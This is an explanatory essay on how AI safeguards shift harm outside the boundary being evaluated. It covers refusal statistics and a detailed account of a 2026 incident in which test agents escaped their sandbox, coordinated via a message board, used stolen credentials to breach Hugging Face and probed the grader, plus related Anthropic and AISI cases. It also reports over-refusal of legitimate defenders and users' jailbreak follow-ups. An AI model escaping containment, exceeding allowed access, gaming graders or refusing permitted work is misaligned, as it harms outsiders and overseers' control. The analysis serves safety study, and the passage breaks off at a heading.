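# When AI safety measures push harm outside the boundary being evaluated

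## What it means for a safeguard to move harm

A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system. Safeguards include chatbot refusals, filters that scan for dangerous requests, monitors, age limits, labels on AI-generated images and extra training that corrects bad behaviour. Developers and regulators usually judge a safeguard by what happens in one place, such as the replies of one chatbot or the accounts on one service. If harm shifts elsewhere, the safeguard looks more effective than it is. In the worst case, it increases total harm even though every number its owner collects improves.

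Suppose a company finds that people use its chatbot to write scam messages, such as fake notices from a bank. It counts 200 of them in a month and installs a filter that refuses these requests. The next month it counts 20, a fall of 90%. Of two people the filter turned away, one gives up, while the other pastes the same request into a rival chatbot and has the message a minute later. The company's records show the same thing for both people, a refusal with no further activity.

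The *evaluation boundary* is the set of outputs, sessions, models, people and channels that an evaluation counts, along with the time period it covers. The company's boundary includes only one chatbot, so the rival chatbot is outside it. *Displacement* is harm that occurs outside the boundary because of a safeguard inside it. The second scammer's message is displacement because the rival chatbot would not have written it without the filter.

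The same 90% fall is also consistent with three other situations. Scammers who never used the company's chatbot may keep using other ones, with or without the filter. Harm of this kind, which would have occurred outside the boundary either way, is a *coverage gap*. Alternatively, the filter and the company's count may both work by looking for the names of banks. Users learn to leave the name out and add it afterwards, so the count falls even though the chatbot still writes scams. In this case, called *masking*, the harm or the tendency to cause it remains, but the safeguard stops the test from showing it. Finally, some scammers may decide that chatbots are no longer worth the trouble and stop using all of them. When a safeguard inside the boundary also reduces harm outside it, that reduction is a *spillover benefit*.

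The table below illustrates the four cases with invented numbers. Each cell outside the last column gives the number of scam messages per month with the filter in place.

| What happened | The company's count | Its chatbot's true output | Other chatbots' output | Other chatbots' output had there been no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap only | 20 | 20 | 500 | 500 |
| Displacement | 20 | 20 | 572 | 500 |
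| Masking | 20 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Spillover benefit | 20 | 20 | 470 | 500 |

The company sees only its own count, which is 20 in every row. It matters which row is true because the remedies differ. Masking calls for a better test, while a coverage gap calls for a wider measure, or at least a more modest claim, because in the top row the filter works well but scam messages overall fall only about a quarter, from 700 to 520. Displacement is the only row in which the filter itself adds to the harm elsewhere.

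A safeguard can displace harm by prompting evasion or by causing side effects. NIST's *Threat Shifting*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes adversaries who change their targets or intent in response to safeguards they perceive. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in scientific publishing, separates such evasion from side effects, which can arise without any strategy. For example, a journal that screens for AI-written text may wrongly flag honest authors and leave its editors with extra checking to do. If the journal's evaluation counts only the AI text caught, both effects fall outside the boundary and count as displacement.

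### What would have happened anyway

To tell displacement from a coverage gap, evaluators need to know how much harm would have occurred outside the boundary without the safeguard. Comparing one month with the next does not show this. Suppose other chatbots wrote 400 scam messages in the month before the filter and 500 in the month after. If a free new model came out in that second month and would have attracted the extra scammers anyway, the filter displaced none of the 100 additional messages. Displacement can also occur while outside harm falls. If the count fell from 600 messages to 550 but would have fallen to 478 without the filter, 72 messages were displaced.

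People debating the release of AI models already use a test of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines "marginal risk" as the extent to which a release "counterfactually increases risk" beyond what existing models and other technologies pose. The test for displacement makes the same comparison for a protective measure.

Displacement can also distort a randomised experiment. Suppose the company gives the filter to a random half of its accounts, and each half would otherwise have produced 100 scam messages. The filter stops 90 in its own half, but some of the refused users hold a second account in the other half, and 36 of the messages reappear there. The company sees 10 messages in one half and 136 in the other, and concludes that the filter prevented 126. It actually prevented 54, which is 90 minus the 36 that moved. *Principles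 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists interference between participants among the threats to such trials, and recommends choosing the unit of randomisation to match how people affect one another. Here that might mean randomising by person or region instead of by account.

### Where a boundary can be too narrow

The most common narrow boundary is probably the single reply. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 143 rely on exchanges of one message and one answer. Such a test cannot detect harm that builds up over a conversation. A test of the whole session can, but it misses what happens when the user starts a new one. Tracking harm by account misses the user's other accounts, tracking it by model misses other models, and even tracking it across all AI models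 misses search engines and knowledgeable friends.

The step from one model to many has drawn the most argument. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor object to the assumption that safety belongs to a model. They say it has led people, among other things, to invest heavily in attacking models before release to find their faults, and to look for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. One can accept their point about boundaries without going that far. We still learn something about a model by testing it alone, and the result misleads only when someone reads it as a fact about harm in the world.

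Boundaries also differ by channel. A company may monitor its chat window but not the interface through which programmers reach the same model, or people may read a team of AI agents' message board but not its shared folder. Boundaries differ by population too. An age limit can protect the children on one site while its evaluation leaves out the children who left and the adults who now have to prove their age. The list of harms also acts as a boundary. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of their 210 benchmarks as testing only predefined risks.

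What an evaluation counts also depends on when it happens. Tests before release do not count what people do with a model afterwards, and a count taken in the first month misses users who need two months to find a way round a safeguard. Timing can have a large effect even within a single test. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) use "evaluation boundary" more narrowly, to mean when an AI agent's test run stops, when the evaluator scores it and how runs are kept apart. They replayed a fixed series of actions, with no model involved, in which a program asks a separate service on the same computer to change a stored value and the service does so after a delay of between zero and a quarter of a second. Scoring when the program stopped gave 50 successes in 200 runs, while waiting for the service to finish gave 200 in 200. In a further test, pairs of runs shared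 the service, and the late change from the earlier run altered the result of the later one in 150 of 200 pairs. This never happened when each run had its own storage. The actions were identical throughout, so the differences came from changing the boundary. Casheekar and Tangirala built the delays in on purpose, so the counts do not measure how often real tests go wrong this way.

### Counting the net effect

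The accounting is simple:

net change in harm = change inside the boundary + change outside the boundary

The *displacement rate* is the increase in harm outside the evaluated boundary divided by the reduction inside it. Both changes are measured relative to what would have happened without the safeguard. At a rate of 0.2, the added harm outside offsets a fifth of the reduction inside. At a rate of 1, the safeguard leaves total harm unchanged, and above 1 it increases total harm.

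Criminologists and climate policy researchers encountered this problem well before AI researchers did. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, part of a US guide for police, gives the example of an operation that cuts 100 crimes in its target area and adds 50 in a comparison area, for a net reduction of 50. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's climate panel, defines "carbon leakage" in the same way as the displacement rate, as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action divided by the reduction within them.

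Research on policing and on carbon policy has found different rates of displacement. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that crime displacement is the exception, tends to be smaller than the gains, and is no more likely than spillover benefits. For carbon, the IPCC cites a 2005 model by Babiker with leakage from 25% to 130%, depending on the assumptions, along with other studies that give reasons why the highest rates are unlikely. It would be rash to apply either finding to AI, because a chatbot user can switch services by opening another browser tab, while a burglar has to get to know a new neighbourhood and a steelmaker has to build a new plant.

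A refusal rate can't serve as either term in the sum, because both must be in units of harm. Yu and colleagues suggest partly correcting for this by multiplying the share of requests that a model answers by how often people make such requests in real use. By their figures, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Although these rates are close, the estimated exposure is about 1 harmful answer per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate or toxicity, which people ask for more often.

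For refusals, the displacement rate splits into three factors:

displacement rate = s × a × v

Here s is the share of refused users who take the request elsewhere, a is the share of those users who get an answer there, and v is the harm of that answer relative to an answer from the guarded service.

The invented filter from earlier stops 180 harmful answers a month, and one unit here is the harm that one of those answers would have done. If half of the refused users try elsewhere (s = 0.5) and other services answer 80% of their 90 requests (a = 0.8), the users obtain 72 answers. If each does half as much harm as the original would have (v = 0.5), the 72 answers add 36 units outside the boundary. The displacement rate is then 36/180, or 0.2, and harm falls by a net 144 units. If each outside answer instead does twice as much harm as the original (v = 2), with s and a unchanged, the outside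 harm is 144 units, the rate is 0.8 and the net fall is only 36 units. At v = 2.5, the filter produces no net reduction in harm, because the 72 answers do as much harm as the 180 it stopped.

Whether v is above or below 1 depends on where people go. Users can reach a *hosted model* only through its provider's service, where the provider can filter and log what they do. Anyone can download an *open-weight model*'s parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model without the developer's filters or logs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers of closed models often combine special training with content classifiers and enforcement of their usage rules; of these safeguards, only the training is included in a downloaded copy.

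A weaker model may write a clumsier scam, which lowers v. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimate that strict moderation by proprietary models lets lower-quality open-source models compete for risky prompts, which gives some reason to expect users to move to them. But a user who leaves a guarded service no longer sees its warnings, and the service can no longer stop them by closing their account or keep logs that an investigator might later need. Where these measures would have limited the damage, v can exceed 1 even though the other model is weaker.

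A related quantity is *uplift*, the extra success a person gains from an AI system over the next best means available, though usage varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that the research institute RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes dividing a person's performance with AI by their performance alone, so that 5 means a fivefold improvement. For questions of displacement, using "alone" as the baseline overstates how much harm a safeguard prevents. Someone with a second, equally capable chatbot gets no uplift from the first one over the next best means, and loses nothing when it refuses. In the formula, s, a and v all equal 1 in this case.

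The formula uses averages, so it can mislead when some users do much more harm than others. In another invented example, 90 of 100 refused users are idly curious and 10 are determined. The curious users all give up, while the determined ones all go elsewhere and get an equally harmful answer, so s = 0.1, a = 1, v = 1, and the displacement rate appears to be 0.1. But if a determined user does ten times as much harm with an answer as a curious one, the filter removed 190 units of harm inside the boundary (90 from the curious and 100 from the determined), and 100 of them came back outside. The true rate is about 0.53. The people who most want an answer are presumably the most likely to keep looking, so a head count will tend to make the safeguard look more effective than it is. The formula also allows only one request elsewhere per refusal, but a user who discovers an unfiltered service may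 well stay there and ask for more.

Anyone can estimate a by sending the refused prompts to other services and counting the answers. Estimating v takes judgement about harm, but an evaluator can at least compare the two answers side by side. The provider cannot measure s from its own logs, which end when the user leaves. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measures how far a refusal lowers the chance that a user sends another message, but not where the user goes next. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of refusals by models that take images as well as text, gives no estimate of net safety cost, partly because "a refused user often has other routes to the same answer". If a is 0.8 and v is 1, a provider that can place s only between 0.1 and 0.9 can conclude only that its 180 stopped answers reduced harm by between 50 and 166 units.

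## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI models for hacking ability when the models, without being told to, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI was running the test to find out how dangerous the models were, so a safety measure harmed a company that had no part in it. When Hugging Face's staff then turned to commercial AI models for help tracing the intruder, those models' safeguards blocked much of the work.

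### How the breach unfolded

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. In each one, a model must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. In its first statement on the breach, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) explained that it runs such tests without the classifiers that stop its released models from pursuing high-risk hacking, because it wants to know the most a model can do. The models worked as *agents*, running commands and taking many steps on their own. Each agent had its own *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but could install software through an internal service that fetched packages from outside.

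Agents had been misusing that service since May. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, agents in training runs first left notes there for one another and then, by May 26, used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed around that time. On June 27, a security tool flagged agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked the service out. OpenAI closed the holes it had found and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board, which the leaders of the response did not yet know existed.

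By July 8 agents had set up a new board and found another way to the internet. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them for the others. Over the next three days agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on dozens of its servers and copy four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose system it was. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, over activity inside OpenAI's network. On July 20, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI's investigators matched the credentials they found to the ones that Hugging Face had already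 replaced.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events and later counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). The agents also got into four accounts on four other services. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and has since locked away. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that same month, played a smaller part and also ran with reduced safeguards.

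In its first statement, OpenAI said the agents' motive was to steal the test's answers. Wijk and Cotra, of the evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, disagreed after six days at OpenAI's offices. They concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its version of the program made no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR took no payment for the review, which mostly covered July 7 to 13 and did not verify OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove non-public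 information from the text, but the reviewers wrote that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions.

### A safety test that harmed an outsider

When a model fails a hacking task with its filters on, an evaluator cannot tell whether it lacked the skill or the filter stopped it. This matters because users sometimes get around filters, and a thief who copied the model's parameters could run it without them. Developers therefore first measure what the model can do without filters, then use the result to decide how much protection it needs. That result is a poor predictor of how the model will behave for ordinary customers. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

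The breach was a case of displacement, because the test was itself a safeguard and without it these agents would not have attacked Hugging Face that week. ExploitGym's score counts flags, so it could not reflect the damage. Nobody can calculate a displacement rate, because that would require estimating how much harm OpenAI prevents by knowing what its models can do. Cancelling the test would not have kept Hugging Face safe either, since agents had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials during training runs in May. OpenAI found no evidence linking that activity to the July breach.

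OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods during the investigation, when it could already see the incident's patterns. Even so, the purpose of the test hardly justifies the omission. Filters have to be removed because they change what the model can do, but a monitor that only watches, and stops a run only when it leaves the sandbox, has little effect on the measurement.

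Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, bases a design for test environments on this distinction. Evaluators may relax selected safeguards inside the sandbox, while a second set of controls around it stays on and out of the agents' reach. Monitoring runs through a one-way channel, so the agents get no feedback from it. Lu concedes that an agent may still notice the monitoring and change its behaviour, and that closer monitoring takes more computing power and reviewers' time. Stopping an agent may also leave behind programs it has started or work it has delegated, and cannot undo a change to another organisation's system.

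OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own past hacking tests. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a separate case and described it in its *Incident Report* (2026).

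| Tester | How agents reached the internet | Runs with unsanctioned activity | Who was affected | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke out through unknown software flaws | About 700 agents joined the attack | Hugging Face and accounts on four other services | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic | A testing partner's environment was open by mistake | 6 of 141,006 | Three organisations | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest case |
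| AISI | Access was open by design | 10 of 122 | An open-source project and its maintainers, among others | AISI's security team, within about three days |

Anthropic's rate is about one run in 23,500, and AISI's is about one in 12. The rates are not comparable because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted every out-of-scope action, while Anthropic searched runs in which access was merely possible and counted only break-ins. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, partly because a human maintainer refused the malicious code that an agent had submitted, whereas in Anthropic's most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data.

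In all three cases, agents strayed when the intended route did not work. OpenAI had accidentally set impossible tasks, the fictional target in some of Anthropic's runs was out of reach, and a faulty prompt from AISI implied that no permitted solution existed. This can't be the whole explanation, because AISI's agents sometimes strayed even when they had everything they needed. Still, it would be an easy precaution to check that a task is solvable before setting thousands of agents to work on it.

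The incidents also have in common that the harm fell on outsiders, while the developer learned what its model can do and the public may eventually get a safer product. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and work out whose data the agents had seen. None of these outsiders had agreed to take part in a test, and some did not know they had been part of one. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected in its case before it published, and neither had detected the intrusion. If Anthropic had not searched its old transcripts, that harm might never have been counted.

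I think skipping the tests would expose far more people, since the same abilities would then reach the public unmeasured. That is a reason to test, but the dispute is about how much to spend on containing the tests. AISI admitted that it had accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

All three organisations have since tightened their practice. AISI now requires a positive reason for granting internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company asks of outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards: a sealed sandbox by default, solvable tasks, explicit limits in the prompt, and a live monitor that ends a run when an agent breaks those limits. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all evaluations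 where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. On June 27, its staff had linked an alarm to agents misusing the network but let the run continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### When filters blocked the defenders

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze its full log of the intruder's actions and reconstruct the attack. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The analysis required sending these models large volumes of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says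 the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Using a local model also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, on Hugging Face's systems. A company has good reason to keep such material away from outside services during a breach, so a local model might have been the better choice even if the commercial ones had answered.

The harm that the safeguard shifted to Hugging Face was lost time, since the requests themselves were harmless wherever they were sent. Hugging Face did not report how much time it lost. It was unusually well placed to recover because its business is working with open models. A hospital or a small firm might have had nothing to switch to. The providers' counts are unlikely to show any of this, because a provider that measures success by the number of hacking requests it blocks would count Hugging Face's blocked requests as successes.

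Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an attack, but added: "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". At the time, the company thought the attacker was using either a hosted model tricked past its safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight one. The intruders were in fact OpenAI's own models, running with reduced safeguards because OpenAI had chosen to test them that way. This strengthens the caveat, because it makes the breach evidence of what filters prevent as well as of what they get wrong.

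It is also a single case, and *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that it does not show that commercial models generally fail people responding to attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, gives a broader picture. It analysed 2,390 conversations, each a single request and reply, from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

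The refusal rate varied widely by task, from 43.8% for making systems harder to attack and 34.3% for analysing malware down to zero for analysing logs. The zero is surprising because Hugging Face was trying to analyse logs. The likely explanation is that its logs were full of attack commands. In Scale's data, 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused, compared with 11.2% of the rest. But the words alone do not explain the pattern. Campbell and colleagues trained a program to predict refusals from a numerical summary of a request's whole meaning, and it ranked a refused request above an answered one about 83% of the time. The figure was 57% for a program that used only whether the request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation, and guessing would give 50%.

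Oddly, models were more likely to refuse defenders who said they had permission. The refusal rate was 21.8% for requests with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) and 11.6% for those without. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the requests without these phrases, the rate fell to 13.7%. One explanation is that attackers often claim to be authorised, so training has taught models to treat the claim as suspicious.

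This result needs more caution than the others. The 21.8% refusal rate applies only to conversations containing such phrases. Based on the study's other percentages, these were about 6% of the total, or roughly 135 conversations, so the fall to 13.7% means about 11 fewer refusals. Campbell and colleagues describe the step as rephrasing refused prompts. If they resent only those prompts, the rate could only fall, and some of the fall could have occurred without rephrasing because models do not always give the same answer twice. They report no comparison in which the same prompts were resent unchanged. In the one example they print, the rewrite also changed the stated purpose. The student in that example wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The request may have been legitimate in a competition, but refusing it without more information was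 not clearly a mistake.

The refusal counts were also rough. The researchers used a program to detect refusals and checked 200 of its decisions by hand. The reported agreement rates imply that people rejected 35 of the 100 refusals the program had marked and found 5 it had missed. The study's methods include comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but it reports no result, so it offers no evidence that refusals made anyone's defence worse. I would rely on the study for the finding that these models turned away some legitimate defenders, more often when their requests resembled attacks, but it is weak support for the idea that honesty about one's role backfires.

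Newer models may behave differently, and an investigator usually has a long conversation with a model instead of sending one message. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) introduces a more suitable test, in which researchers put 150 natural cybersecurity requests to models both directly and in two conversational settings.

### Trusted access

Better-trained filters can reduce these errors but not remove them, because an attacker and a defender may need the same analysis of the same file. A claim of good intentions in the prompt does not help much, since anyone can type it. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), Scale's summary of the study, proposes making authorisation part of the system around the model instead of text in a prompt.

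Trusted-access programmes do roughly that. Organisations apply, and those the provider accepts get access that the general public does not. After the breach, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and urged other defenders to apply. Anthropic gives some partners models with reduced cyber safeguards for defensive work.

This seems a good answer for a large company with a security team, if the company applies in time. Hugging Face joined only after it needed the help. An organisation that has never thought about AI in its security planning will probably discover the problem in the middle of an attack, when it has little time to fill in an application. Membership would also not have solved the privacy problem, because the logs and credentials would still have gone to an outside provider.

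Trusted access also creates a risk, because more organisations run powerful models with fewer safeguards, the condition under which the test agents got loose. AISI could switch off the developers' filters because it was a trusted partner. Checking that defenders have no wish to attack anyone does not remove this risk, since AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic had no such wish either. Anthropic appears to have seen the connection, since it is preparing rules for partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, modelled on its rules for outside testers. A programme that gives defenders models with fewer safeguards should probably require the same containment as a hacking test whenever an agent works unattended.

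### Harm before release

It is becoming harder to defend the common view that an AI model becomes dangerous to the public when it is released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources and reports that many employees at the two companies no longer think their strongest internal models can be safely released. One proposal under debate is to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

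Internal use reduces some risks, because strangers cannot ask the model for help with a crime and the company can in principle watch everything it does. But as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use puts the model close to the company's own networks, where customers never are, and the agents at OpenAI eventually gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. It also leaves fewer outsiders to notice when something goes wrong, which mattered in this case because an outsider noticed first. A company that counts harm only from release onwards would count none from a model it never releases, including the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

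The companies' safety policies already cover some internal use of their models. OpenAI said it would take its findings to the bodies that oversee its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, AI safety experts thought the breach showed that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI later wrote that its next series of models, Astra, might reach that level, and extended its monitoring to all use of those models with tools. Anthropic had monitored its internal coding agents for months before the incidents, but admitted that this monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Both companies had therefore identified internal use as something to monitor, but the gap was in the internal use that served safety.

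Governments have begun to fill the gap with guidance. Lu cites joint advice from three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA) on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, and Australian advice on securing test environments.

Whether binding law would cover a case like this one depends on when a developer's duties begin and what counts as an incident. A duty that starts when a company puts a model on the market would never have applied to OpenAI's prototype. A threshold of deaths or enormous financial losses would exclude the breach at Hugging Face, which lost credentials and a limited amount of internal data. A rule covering only harm to the developer's own customers would exclude it too, since OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. These are the provisions to check in California's SB 53 and in the EU AI Act and its code of practice, which set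 rules for developers of the most capable models.

Any reporting deadline also needs a starting point. For this breach, it could have been late May, when a team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission; June 27, when responders traced an alarm to the message board; or July 20, when investigators connected their agents to a victim. Only the last date falls after the harm, so a deadline that started then would have given outsiders no warning.

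## What users do after a chatbot refuses

After commercial models refused to help Hugging Face trace its intruder, the company's staff switched to an open-weight model and finished the job. Critics of strict refusals often argue that ordinary users do the same, so a refusal only sends them to a weaker or less guarded model. This is true only if refused users leave, find another model and get what they wanted from it. Researchers have measured fairly well how often users leave, at least for older models, but they know much less about where those users go.

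### Leaving the conversation

Comparing refused users with everyone else overstates how much refusals discourage people from continuing. Refusals mostly follow risky prompts, and people who send risky prompts write fewer follow-up messages even when the model answers. With Koala-13b, an early open-weight chatbot, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. After Kireyev adjusted for what users had asked, the gap shrank to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

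A company could run an experiment instead, but it would have to answer dangerous requests on purpose for some of its users. Kireyev used existing logs as a substitute. Chatbots generate their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. Ten conversations contain the same prompt to GPT-4 Turbo, a request for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto* in which a character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused in nine and complied in one. If only chance decided which conversations got a refusal, any difference in what users did next is an effect of the refusal.

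Exact duplicates are too rare to support a whole analysis, so Kireyev also uses prompts that are merely similar. A language model turns each user's first message into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, and OpenAI's moderation tool adds a score for how risky the message is. Messages with a score near zero drop out. For the rest, one statistical model estimates how likely a refusal was, and two others estimate how likely the user was to write again after a refusal and after an answer. Combining them gives the average effect on the conversations in which the model actually refused:

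effect = chance that the user wrote again after the refusal − chance that the user would have written again after an answer

In large samples, the combination gives the right result if either the refusal estimates or the continuation estimates are accurate.

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Four models appear in two datasets each, which makes 19 combinations of model and dataset. Thirteen of these had enough refusals for a precise estimate. In the table, "general" means an ordinary sample of WildChat traffic and "risky" means a sample chosen for its risky messages.

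| Model and conversations | Change in share of users who wrote again (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
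| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, risky) | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, general) | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (WildChat, risky) | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, no chat or safety training (LMSYS) | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (WildChat, risky) | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

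Seven of the thirteen results show a significant loss, from 2.9 to 17.4 points. The other six show no significant effect, but not all of them are evidence that refusals are harmless to a provider. The GPT-4.1-mini result rules out a loss of more than about 0.7 points, while the result for GPT-4o-mini on risky messages is compatible with a loss of 11.5 points. The two GPT-4o results come from the same version of the model, so the difference between them probably reflects who was asking, and what for, more than how the model refused.

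The losses look small partly because most people stop after one exchange anyway. Kireyev's figures imply that in GPT-4o's risky conversations, about 10% of refused users would have written again if the model had answered, and about 7% did. Across the seven significant results, refusals stopped between a quarter and a half of the users who would otherwise have continued.

These estimates assume that, among prompts with similar meaning and risk, nothing that makes a refusal more likely also changes whether the user continues. A phrase meant to trick the model could violate this assumption if it affects whether the model refuses but the 1,024 numbers don't capture it. Kireyev calculated that, for six of the thirteen estimates, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. The other seven are less secure. The method also requires refusals to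 be somewhat unpredictable. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and did so too consistently for Kireyev to get a precise estimate, so the strictest models can be the hardest to study.

The method treats conversations as independent, but many were not. In the three largest WildChat sets, 77% to 84% of the matched pairs came from a single internet address. One user sent GPT-4 Turbo the same question twice in a month, dropped the conversation in which it refused and continued the one in which it answered. Some people who left a conversation may therefore have stayed with the service and opened a new chat with the same model. When Kireyev matched only across different users, the losses were at least as large, so repeat users do not explain the effect.

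It is harder to tell from these logs when users leave a service for good. Kireyev cites an earlier study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failed exchange. But bank customers can call staff instead, so that figure is weak evidence about people who want something no bank employee would help with.

Users who stayed mostly kept trying to get the content they had been refused. Kireyev had a language model classify 3,046 messages that followed a refusal. Of the messages that weren't empty, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% escalated to tricks such as asking the model to play a character without rules. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the follow-ups were empty messages, which make the model generate another reply, and a spot check found that the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to produce. A provider that counts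 each first refusal as a prevented harm would include cases where the same chatbot supplied the content a moment later.

The conversations date from April 2023 to July 2025, and the newest model in them, GPT-4.1-mini, came out in April 2025. Both collections come from free research sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against applying the numbers to consumer products. People with a paid subscription and months of saved chats may be slower to leave, or quicker to complain.

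### Preferring another model's answer

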